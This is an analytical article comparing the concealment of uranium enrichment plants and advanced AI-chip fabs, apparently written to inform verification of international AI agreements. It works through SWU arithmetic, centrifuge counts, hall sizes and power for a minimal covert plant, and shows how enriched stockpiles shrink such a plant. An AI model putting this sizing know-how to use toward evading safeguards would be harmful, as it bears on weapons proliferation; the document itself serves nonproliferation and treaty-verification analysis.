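# Hiding a leading-edge chip fab compared with hiding a uranium enrichment plant

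## What the two kinds of plant do, and what it means to hide one

Governments closely watch uranium enrichment plants and semiconductor fabs because of what their products make possible. An enrichment plant raises the share of one isotope in uranium, enough to fuel a power station or, with more work, to arm a nuclear weapon. A fab makes computer chips on discs of silicon, and the most advanced fabs make the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Several states have built enrichment plants in secret. Researchers who propose international limits on AI have had to ask whether a state could also build a fab in secret, because many of their proposals depend on controlling the supply of AI chips and would fail if there were an unknown source. They usually conclude that building a secret fab for advanced chips would be very difficult or impossible.

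### Enriching uranium

Uranium from a mine is more than 99 percent uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a fission chain reaction. Nearly all commercial reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Uranium with more than 20 percent uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and nuclear weapons generally use about 90 percent.

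The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1 percent. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A gas centrifuge then spins this gas in a cylinder at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre, producing one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Each stage feeds its enriched stream to the next stage and, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sends its depleted stream back to the previous one. Centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumped the gas through hundreds of porous barriers and used huge amounts of electricity. The change made it practical to build small enrichment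 plants, which are easy to overlook.

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). *Uranium Enrichment*, an introduction for customers from the US enrichment company Centrus Energy, describes the SWU as a measure of the effort needed to raise the uranium-235 share. The figure depends on how much uranium enters the plant, how much leaves in each stream, and the uranium-235 share of each, but not on the type of machine. An analyst who knows a plant's yearly capacity in SWU can therefore work out how much reactor fuel, or how much weapons material instead, it could make in a year.

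Most of the enrichment effort comes early. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. Ignoring losses along the way, that kilogram is in 25 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment and in a little over 1 kg at 90 percent. So more than four fifths of the unwanted material is gone by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. The SWU required are not exactly proportional to the weight discarded, but they follow the same pattern.

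This is why the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Urenco plant at Almelo in the Netherlands is licensed to enrich to at most 6 percent, but the technology in such plants can also produce weapons-grade uranium, as *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* notes. That report is from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. *Uranium Enrichment*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, instead stresses that uranium for weapons would have to come from plants specially designed to enrich to at least 90 percent. The two statements are compatible, because a plant laid out for reactor fuel is not ideal for making weapons material, but its operator can change how the centrifuges are arranged and fed.

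### Making chips

A fab starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are 300 millimetres across in modern plants. It builds circuits on them in layers, starting with the transistors, which are microscopic switches, and then adding many levels of metal wiring above them. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive material. A scanner shines light through a patterned plate called a mask to project a reduced image of the pattern onto the coating, one small rectangle at a time, until it has covered the wafer. Developing removes parts of the coating according to the pattern, and an etching machine removes the film exposed there. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times,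 in a sequence of a thousand or more steps that takes months.

The scanner limits how fine the pattern can be, because shorter wavelengths of light print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for the finer layers use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV scanners work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors instead of lenses. A fab can also make dense chips with a DUV scanner by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

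The nanometre figure in a manufacturing process's name labels a generation and no longer measures any particular part of the chip. In 2026 the leading edge means roughly the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations. Nvidia's H100, the AI processor that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, is made with a process in the 5-nanometre family.

All this happens in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Some circuits still fail. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, called dies, and the share that work is the yield. A wafer with room for 60 large processors and a yield of one half gives 30 usable ones. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect, and AI processors are among the largest dies made.

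A working processor die must still be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an AI chip. HBM consists of stacked memory dies and comes from separate fabs with their own processes. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory side by side, with very dense wiring between them. Each of these stages has few suppliers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count one maker of EUV scanners (the Dutch company ASML) and three of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), while TSMC dominates both advanced packaging and the production of the processors themselves.

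A centrifuge plant repeats one kind of machine many times, so a smaller plant is largely the same thing with fewer machines. A fab, by contrast, uses a long sequence of different machines and needs at least one of each to finish a single wafer. Its processors also can't be used without a source of memory and packaging.

### Existence, purpose and output

Hiding a plant can mean hiding its *existence*, its *purpose* or its *output*. A state may hide a plant's existence by putting it underground or somewhere nobody has looked. It may hide the purpose of a building that everyone can see, by passing off an enrichment hall as a workshop or a leading-edge fab as a plant that makes simpler electronics. Even when outsiders know where the plant is and what kind of plant it is, the operator may hide its output.

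According to the IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, inspectors at a known enrichment plant have to detect the removal of uranium from the declared flow, the production of extra enriched uranium from unreported feed, and enrichment above the declared maximum. The particular worry in the last case is highly enriched uranium, and the guide adds that some plants could begin producing it sooner than inspectors used to assume.

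Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, set out a similar scheme for chips as part of a hypothetical chip-accounting system. An operator could hide output by under-reporting what its declared machines produce or by installing undeclared machines inside a declared fab. A state could also hide a fab's existence or purpose by running it undeclared. One could add a change of product to Baker's list. The masks determine which circuit a fab prints, so a leading-edge fab that openly makes phone processors could print AI processors on much the same equipment.

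It also matters who the plant is hidden from. An undeclared plant is one its owner has not reported to those entitled to know about it, but others may already have found it. Baker recounts that Iran told the IAEA about its enrichment plant at Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, and reportedly only after learning that their intelligence services knew. The plant was undeclared for years, and those services knew about it for part of that time.

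### Who looks

Nuclear facilities have a standing inspectorate, the IAEA. In 2024 it applied safeguards, its system of reports and inspections, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By its count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by the middle of 2025. Most of these agreements require the state to declare all its nuclear material and to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. At a commercial centrifuge plant, inspectors check the whole inventory once a year and return for interim visits, usually monthly. They also enter the cascade halls unannounced to look for new valves, pipes or withdrawal points. They aim to have every shipment and receipt available for checking and to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random.

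These routines are best at checking output. Finding an undeclared plant is a separate and harder safeguards objective. Many states have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that for 2024 the agency could draw its broadest conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use, for only 75 of the 137 states with such protocols. Inspectors can also lose access to known sites. In February 2026 the IAEA (2026) was still offering to discuss with Iran how its inspectors might enter the nuclear facilities damaged in the previous year's attacks.

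To find undeclared sites, the IAEA relies on national intelligence services, which have spies, intercepted communications and better satellites. Baker looked at the four states where the agency had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, the agency used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council gave it after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the agency's ordinary procedures had played the main role, though almost all the examples come from states without an additional protocol in force.

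Private analysts now do some of this work too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Open Nuclear Network used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The research group Epoch AI has combined satellite images with building permits and company documents to locate large AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it identified hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Journalists add information from company records and from people who have worked at a site.

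There is no AI treaty under which anyone inspects fabs, only proposals. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include watching for the construction of new fabs and inspecting known ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let chip production continue with monitoring. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include fab inspections. For now, the search for a hidden fab would fall to intelligence services, export-control officials and anyone else who was interested.

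### The claim that a secret fab is infeasible

Baker's version is the oldest and most cautious. Baker wrote in 2023 that chips could "theoretically" come from undeclared fabs, and that three methods might reveal them: satellites and other national intelligence, records of what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Baker doesn't develop this further. Baker tentatively rates the full accounting system as highly reliable, but the measures singled out as likely to catch at least 90 percent of attempts all operate at declared sites, so they don't directly help find an undeclared fab. Baker also notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, which makes hidden fabs easier to find. But centrifuge plants release distinctive particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker saw no obvious equivalent for AI.

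Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident. In a note to a table of verification methods, they write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules together with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Elsewhere they say that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that the chain behind them is narrow enough for monitors to track critical items such as EUV scanners, which would probably make it possible to prevent covert production for years. They add that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and that a state would struggle to build advanced production without them. Their judgement depends on how much the monitors cover and on whether another way of making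 chips appears, perhaps with the help of very capable AI. It is a strong judgement, because they assume an adversary state ready to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They acknowledge that many verification methods require secret chip production to be infeasible, but leave the fuller discussion of how to ensure this to other work.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the bluntest claim, that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the necessary size and complexity make such fabs infeasible to build. They expect this to hold in the coming years, though less so if the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. They give the point one sentence, with no figures or analysis of detection methods, whereas the same paper estimates the power draw, floor area and cooling equipment of hidden data centres at several sizes and judges where each detection method fails.

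The claim may well be right, but it combines two obstacles that an analyst has to separate. Size, complexity and scarce suppliers make a leading-edge fab hard to build, whether in secret or in the open, and that may be enough to stop a state without a chip industry. A state that already has the engineers and some of the machines would instead have to add a plant without anyone noticing, or misrepresent one that everyone can see. Whether it could do so depends heavily on how big the plant has to be, and none of these sources gives a figure for the smallest fab that would matter.

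## Estimating the smallest enrichment plant that matters

The smallest enrichment plant that matters depends on how much weapons material counts as a threat. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. To make one significant quantity a year at 90 percent enrichment, a plant has to produce 27.8 kg of enriched uranium.

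That target is a convention, and a smaller plant could still be dangerous. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) assumes that a bomb needs only 15 to 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium. A state willing to wait two years for its first significant quantity could also manage with half the machines.

### From the target to separative work

The calculation assigns each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the formula:

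V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, explains that this shape follows from the requirement that a measure of a machine's separating power should not depend on which mixture passes through it. This requirement fixes the second derivative of V at 1/(x(1 − x))², and Dirac's formula is the standard solution to that equation.

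The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of everything that enters it. For P kilograms of product, W of waste and F of feed:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

All the uranium fed into the plant leaves as either product or waste, so F = P + W. The same holds for uranium-235 alone, so F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W, where each x is the enrichment level of that stream. Once the analyst has chosen the three enrichment levels and the amount of product, these two equations give the amounts of feed and waste.

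Suppose the plant takes in natural uranium at 0.711 percent uranium-235 and discards waste at 0.3 percent. It then needs 6,062 kg of feed a year and produces 6,035 kg of waste. The value per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus that of the feed, which is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU a year. That is 193 SWU for each kilogram of product.

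The total is a fairly small difference between two large terms, so it is sensitive to the waste level, which an outsider may not know. Glaser's modelled plant, which left 0.4 percent in the waste, needed only 165 SWU per kilogram of product but used 280 kg of natural uranium instead of 218. The choice of waste level moves the estimate by about 15 percent, which is minor compared with the uncertainty about the machines.

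### Machines, floor area and power

Glaser estimates that a first-generation centrifuge, of the kind Pakistan copied from early European designs, produces 2 to 3 SWU a year. The next generation produces 5 or 6, a European commercial machine of the 1990s about 40, and a very large American design about 330. Producing 5,360 SWU in a year would take roughly 2,140 first-generation machines at 2.5 SWU each, 1,070 next-generation machines at 5 SWU each, 134 of the European commercial machines, or 16 of the American ones.

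The last number, 16 machines, is only arithmetic and doesn't account for the many stages a cascade needs. First-generation machines need 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons level, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008). A plant with very powerful machines would probably need more than 16 machines just to form a cascade, and would then produce more than the target.

The usual reference for floor area is the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). It considered a plant making ten significant quantities a year instead of one, and estimated that it would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres and 300 kilowatts. A footnote gives the assumptions: 200 SWU per kilogram, 5 SWU per machine each year and 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The study counts a significant quantity as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium instead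 of 25 kg of uranium-235, which changes the result by only about a tenth.

The first-generation plant needs about 2,100 square metres at the study's allowance of one square metre per machine, but it might need far less. Wood and colleagues describe a covert plant of about 2,000 first-generation machines, fed with low-enriched uranium, in a building as small as 500 square metres. So the hall for one significant quantity a year could cover the area of two to eight tennis courts, not counting offices, stores or cooling equipment.

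At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, producing 5,360 SWU a year takes 268,000 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 31 kilowatts, about as much as 25 American homes use. Older machines need more energy per SWU, though published figures are harder to find. Physics Today gives 160 watts per square metre for a typical centrifuge plant, which comes to about 340 kilowatts over 2,100 square metres. This is a rough upper figure, because it applies the power density of a typical plant to a hall full of old machines.

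Even 340 kilowatts is small compared with the alternatives. Gaseous diffusion plants use about 10,000 watts per square metre. The National Research Council estimated that a reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, or 25 megawatts for each significant quantity.

### How a stockpile shrinks the plant

The same equations apply to uranium that another plant has already enriched. The first row of the table repeats the result for natural uranium. The other rows assume that the hidden plant strips its waste down to the natural level of 0.711 percent, as Glaser's model does for enriched feed. Every row is for one significant quantity a year.

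| Feed | Feed needed (kg) | SWU | Machines at 2.5 SWU | Machines at 5 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,062 | 5,360 | 2,140 | 1,070 |
| 5 percent | 578 | 1,197 | 480 | 240 |
| 20 percent | 129 | 433 | 173 | 87 |
| 60 percent | 42 | 114 | 46 | 23 |

A state that starts with 5 percent enriched uranium, the upper end of the range for ordinary reactor fuel, needs less than a quarter of the machines. If it starts with 60 percent enriched uranium, it needs about a fiftieth, few enough to fit in a large room. Wood and colleagues give a smaller reduction for reactor-grade feed, a factor of about three, because their feed is only 3.5 percent enriched and their comparison plant leaves more uranium-235 in its waste.

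The smallest counts in the table are lower bounds. The formula assumes a cascade that never mixes gas at different enrichment levels, and real plants fall short of this, sometimes by a lot. Glaser simulated a plant that made weapons material from natural uranium by reusing cascades designed for reactor fuel. It needed 387 SWU per kilogram, more than twice as much as a plant with cascades designed for weapons material.

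Even so, a stockpile changes what an inspector has to look for. The IAEA estimated that in May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 42 kg per significant quantity, that is enough feed for nearly ten. With such a stock, even a very small plant would matter. Inspectors do not know how large Iran's newest plant is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect it, according to Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

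### Checking the estimate against Fordow

Fordow is the best public test of these numbers, because Iran built it in secret and inspectors later measured what was there. It lies inside a mountain near Qom, and Iran declared it only in 2009. The documents that Israel seized from an Iranian archive in 2018 include its plans. Albright and colleagues report a main hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide. Gulf News' *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site* gives its depth as 80 to 90 metres, while The National (2025) gives 80 to 100 metres of rock and reinforced concrete.

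When inspectors first entered Fordow in October 2009, they verified that Iran was building the plant for 16 cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The planned hall covers 3,250 square metres, or about 1.1 per centrifuge, which is very close to the National Research Council's allowance. The inspectors also found a separate utilities building with transformers and water chillers, which an estimate based on the hall alone would miss. Iran told them it would assemble the centrifuges and decontaminate equipment at its larger plant at Natanz, so Fordow did not need room for that work.

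The floor area fits the estimate well, but the output depends on how well the centrifuges perform. At Glaser's 2.5 SWU per machine a year, 3,000 centrifuges do 7,500 SWU a year, enough for 1.4 significant quantities from natural uranium. This agrees with the US government's statement at the time that Fordow could enrich enough for one or two bombs a year. But Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, performed much worse at Natanz. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* used IAEA data to calculate an effective capacity of 0.44 SWU per machine a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) also used actual production and concluded that 3,000 of these machines would need two years to fuel one bomb.

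At 0.44 SWU per machine per year, producing one significant quantity a year from natural uranium would take about 12,000 machines, or four plants the size of Fordow. The Federation of American Scientists judged Fordow badly sized for either a commercial or a military programme, and suggested that it might be one of several plants Iran planned.

The archive suggests a simpler explanation, that the designers never meant to start from natural uranium. In the plans that Albright and colleagues describe, the plant would receive uranium already enriched to 3 percent and produce about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. They estimate that it would have made less than 10 kg a year from natural uranium. The separative-work balance gives about 1,800 SWU for the planned output, or 0.6 SWU per machine, so the planners seem to have expected performance close to what the IR-1 later delivered. The 30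 kg figure comes from Israeli officials who briefed Albright on the archive, and he and his colleagues consider it conservative.

If the estimate is right, Fordow was almost exactly the smallest plant that matters, given poor centrifuges and a supply of low-enriched uranium. Its planned output contains about 27 kg of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity.

Iran also told the inspectors in 2009 that it could refit the plant with more advanced centrifuges, and it later began to do so. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described the installation of four cascades of a newer model, the IR-6. If all 3,000 places held machines that each produced 5 SWU a year, the hall's capacity would be 15,000 SWU a year, over ten times its capacity with machines of 0.44 SWU. An analyst who knows the size of a hall can therefore estimate fairly well how many machines fit inside, but can set only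 a weak limit on what they can produce.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only the enrichment hall, which also needs uranium to enrich. A plant that makes one significant quantity a year from natural uranium uses about 6 tonnes of it annually. This is consistent with the National Academies study, which gives 40 to 80 tonnes for ten significant quantities. Six tonnes of uranium is a small load for a lorry, but if the ore contains 0.1 percent uranium, miners must dig up about 6,000 tonnes of ore. According to the study, mines and mills are easy to identify from satellites. A state could instead import uranium or divert it from a civil programme, but both also risk discovery.

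A conversion plant must then turn the uranium into hexafluoride. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) found that the strikes on Iran in June 2025 put almost 22,000 centrifuges out of action and destroyed the country's ability to make hexafluoride. Any centrifuges Iran had kept elsewhere would still have needed hexafluoride from an existing stock or a new conversion plant. Wood and colleagues proposed that inspectors track natural uranium more closely from the point where it becomes hexafluoride, because a covert enrichment plant is hard to find directly but cannot run without feed.

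After enrichment, the uranium gas from the centrifuges must be converted to metal for a bomb. Iran planned a separate site for this work in the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security (2020) describes a tunnel complex at Parchin, a military site, with underground workshops designed to make uranium metal parts for a few weapons a year. This step adds people and equipment but not much floor space. According to the National Academies study, the parts could be made and the weapon assembled in almost any large building. The study's estimate for a complete clandestine programme is a minimum of several hundred people, any of whom might disclose it.

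These omissions matter most for a state that starts from natural uranium. A state that already has enriched hexafluoride can skip the mine, the mill and the conversion plant, and would need only a small cascade and the metal workshop. Wood and colleagues therefore recommended that states keep enriched uranium away from enrichment plants and store it as an oxide, which cannot go into a centrifuge until a chemical plant has turned it back into gas.

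## Estimating the smallest chip fab that matters

An analyst looking for a hidden fab has no equivalent of the significant quantity to start from. There is no agreement on how much computing power would make a secret stock of chips dangerous, and proposed thresholds vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), while the two most permissive set the threshold at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The strictest would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, about half the number a single good wafer can provide.

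Without an agreed figure, the analyst can pick two round targets, 100,000 and 1 million H100-class processors a year, and see what each requires. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 of them would cross the lowest threshold in seven hours and the highest in about 290 days, so a year's output at the smaller target would be enough to break any of the four agreements. Yet that output would add less than 1 percent to the world's AI computing power, which exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A year's output at the larger target would add about 7 percent.

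### From processors to wafers

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. Dividing the area of a 300-millimetre wafer by this gives 87 dies, but rectangular dies don't fit neatly on a disc, and those that overlap the edge are useless. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

N ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip production excludes a 3-millimetre rim, so d is 294 millimetres. The formula then gives 83 − 23, or about 60 dies per wafer.

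If half of the dies on a wafer work, each wafer provides 30 processors. The smaller target needs about 3,300 wafers a year, or 280 a month, and the larger needs 2,800 a month. Packaging losses raise these numbers by only a few percent, since Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95 to 99 percent for the type of packaging used in the H100.

These numbers are small for the industry. AnandTech infers in *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* that each of TSMC's fabs in Arizona will handle around 25,000 wafers a month. TSMC planned for the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Taiwan to exceed a million wafers a year together, or about 28,000 a month for each phase. The smaller target is therefore about 1 percent of one large fab's capacity, and the larger about 11 percent. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, TSMC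 would finish the wafers for 100,000 processors in about 13 hours.

A secret fab might have a much lower yield than the 50 to 85 percent that Epoch AI gives as typical for advanced processes, because those figures come from experienced manufacturers. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random, which gives a yield of Y = e^(−AD), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die as big as the H100's, a yield of 50 percent corresponds to 0.085 defects per square centimetre. Doubling the defects cuts the yield to 25 percent, and doubling them again cuts it to 6 percent. The model somewhat underestimates the yield of AI processors, because Nvidia sells H100s with some of their computing units switched off, so a die with a defect in one of those units is still usable.

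### Counting scanners

The EUV scanner is the scarcest machine in the fab, so we count it separately. Suppose a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and is available 70 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 15 exposures, one for each EUV layer. The scanner makes 150 × 8,760 × 0.7, or about 920,000, exposures a year, which is enough for about 61,000 wafers.

Published figures suggest that the speed is too high and the availability too low. ASML rates its NXE:3600D scanner at 160 wafers an hour and the newer NXE:3800E at more than 220, as van Gerven reported in the trade magazine Bits&Chips. Both ratings assume a fairly low dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer to expose. In a March 2026 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the real rate at roughly 75 wafers an hour. ASML's average availability was about 75 percent in 2019, according to AnandTech, and Patel now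 puts it at roughly 90 percent.

By Patel's figures, a scanner makes about 590,000 exposures a year. At 15 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 39,000 wafers, a third fewer than the first estimate. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 exposures, so a scanner could process only 30,000 of them a year. The table uses 15 exposures, which is reasonable for the 5-nanometre family that includes the H100.

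| Yield | Wafers a month for 100,000 processors a year | Scanners needed | Wafers a month for 1 million processors a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 160 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 280 | 0.08 | 2,800 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 690 | 0.2 | 6,900 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1,390 | 0.4 | 13,900 | 4.2 |

At a yield of 50 percent, the smaller target would occupy one scanner for about a month of the year. It would need a second scanner only if yield fell below roughly 4 percent. One scanner is enough for a million processors a year if yield stays above about 42 percent.

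Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, provides a rough check on the throughput. T0@st, a news editor at the website TechPowerUp, relayed a Japanese newspaper's report that Rapidus would install ten EUV scanners across two sites. By Patel's figures, processing 25,000 wafers a month with 20 exposures each would also take ten scanners. The match is partly luck, because the second site has its own production plans, but with the faster scanners assumed in the first estimate, the same output would need only six or seven.

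One unaccounted-for scanner could therefore matter. Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV scanners and that ASML makes about 70 more a year. An inspectorate that accounted for 99 percent of the existing machines would still miss two or three, enough to print the processor layers for 2 or 3 million H100-class chips a year. Older machines matter too, since ASML lists the NXE:3400C, which came before the two models above, as suitable for volume production at 7 and 5 nanometres. Each missing scanner will matter more as machines get faster, and ASML expects to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

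The arithmetic also makes known fabs more important. A state would not need a secret building if it could divert 1 percent of the wafers from one large commercial fab, or add a scanner to the eight or so already there. To detect undeclared machines at a declared fab, Baker proposes checking the building against its declared design to find secret rooms, and watching for undeclared purchases of machines and materials. Scher and Thiergart add cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and rate fab inspections as highly feasible. To exclude the smaller target, these measures would have to count wafers with an error below 1 percent.

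A scanner is conspicuous. Intel's *EUV* describes a machine the size of a school bus, with 100,000 parts and a weight of nearly 200 tons. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, gives about 180 tonnes, which matches if Intel means American tons. Intel needed three Boeing 747 cargo planes, 40 freight containers and 20 trucks to deliver one to Oregon. Moving a scanner from Oregon to Ireland took Intel four 747s and more than 35 trucks, with single pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes, according to Engineers Ireland. Designing and building the changes to the Irish building took 18 months, and more than 100 ASML staff supported the installation. Patel puts the price of a scanner at $300 million to $400 million.

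### Why a small output still needs a large building

If a fab shrank in proportion to its output, the smallest one would be easy to overlook. TSMC gives the cleanroom area of each phase of Fab 18 as 58,000 square metres, about double that of a standard logic fab. That is about 2 square metres per wafer of monthly capacity. At that ratio, a fab making 280 wafers a month would need only 580 square metres of cleanroom, about the same as the smallest published estimate for a centrifuge hall.

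No real fab can be that small, because each kind of process step needs its own machine. For each kind of tool, the number required is the monthly wafers times the passes each wafer makes through it, divided by the tool's monthly capacity. The operator has to round each number up to a whole machine. In a large fab the rounding hardly matters. At 280 wafers a month, nearly all the numbers are below one before rounding, so the total stops depending on output and equals the number of different tools the process requires. Most of those tools stand idle most of the time.

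In lithography, for example, Patel counts about 70 patterned layers on a 3-nanometre wafer, of which 20 use EUV light and the other 50 need DUV scanners. At the smaller target, the DUV scanners would handle only about 19 exposures an hour in total, but the fab would still need them, along with the machines that coat the wafers and develop the patterns.

The supporting systems have a similar minimum. The wafers need ultrapure water for cleaning and dozens of high-purity gases and chemicals. The scanner has to align each layer with the one below to within about a nanometre, so the floor must isolate it from the vibration of traffic, pumps and the building's fans. Other equipment must remove toxic and corrosive substances from the exhaust air and waste water.

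NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a US government study, lists the support facilities at the company's new site in Phoenix. They include a central utility plant, a building for chemicals delivered by lorry, a store for speciality gases and a hazardous waste building. Two outside suppliers are building gas plants on the site. A separate water centre neutralises acids, treats ammonia and fluoride, recovers sulphuric acid and removes solids. The electricity company is adding diesel generators to back up the supply to the second fab. A smaller fab could use smaller versions of these systems and have some gases delivered by lorry, but it would still need all the same functions.

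Staff numbers follow the same pattern. NIST expects three complete fabs in Phoenix to employ 3,250 people, or just under 1,100 each. If TSMC equipped only the first fab, to 50 to 70 percent of its planned capacity, NIST estimates that it would still need 1,150 people. The average for three fabs is lower partly because they would share staff and services. Even so, cutting a fab's output by a third or a half saves few jobs, because the operator still needs people who understand every step.

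### Rapidus as a working minimum

The nearest public example of a minimum leading-edge fab is the pilot line Rapidus opened in Chitose, Japan, in April 2025. It started with one EUV scanner and produced a working 2-nanometre prototype transistor that July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Rapidus plans to begin volume production at about 6,000 wafers a month and to reach 25,000 within a year.

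Tom's Hardware also reported that the company must install and calibrate more than 200 tools to support 2-nanometre production. The minimum for H100-class chips is probably lower, because a 5-nanometre process is simpler and some of the 200 tools will be duplicates. But a line with only one of each tool would stop whenever any machine broke down, so its operator would want some duplicates too, which makes 200 tools a fair working figure.

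Rapidus doesn't appear to have published its cleanroom's area, so the analyst has to estimate it. A machine the size of a school bus covers about 30 square metres. Many tools are smaller, but all need space for maintenance, wafer transport and pumps. Allowing 30 to 50 square metres per tool gives a cleanroom of 6,000 to 10,000 square metres, roughly the size of a football pitch and at least ten times the area that simple scaling would suggest. The allowance is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of two. Support buildings would need additional space. Rapidus's site is far larger, at 1.28 square kilometres according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's overview of industrial projects, *各プロジェクトの概要* (2023), but the company also intends to build a second fab.

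The Cabinet Office expected about 1,000 people to work at the Rapidus plant, close to the figure for each fab in Phoenix. Construct Hokkaido reported that the builders expected 2,000 workers at the peak of construction. To learn the process, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to work alongside IBM in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024.

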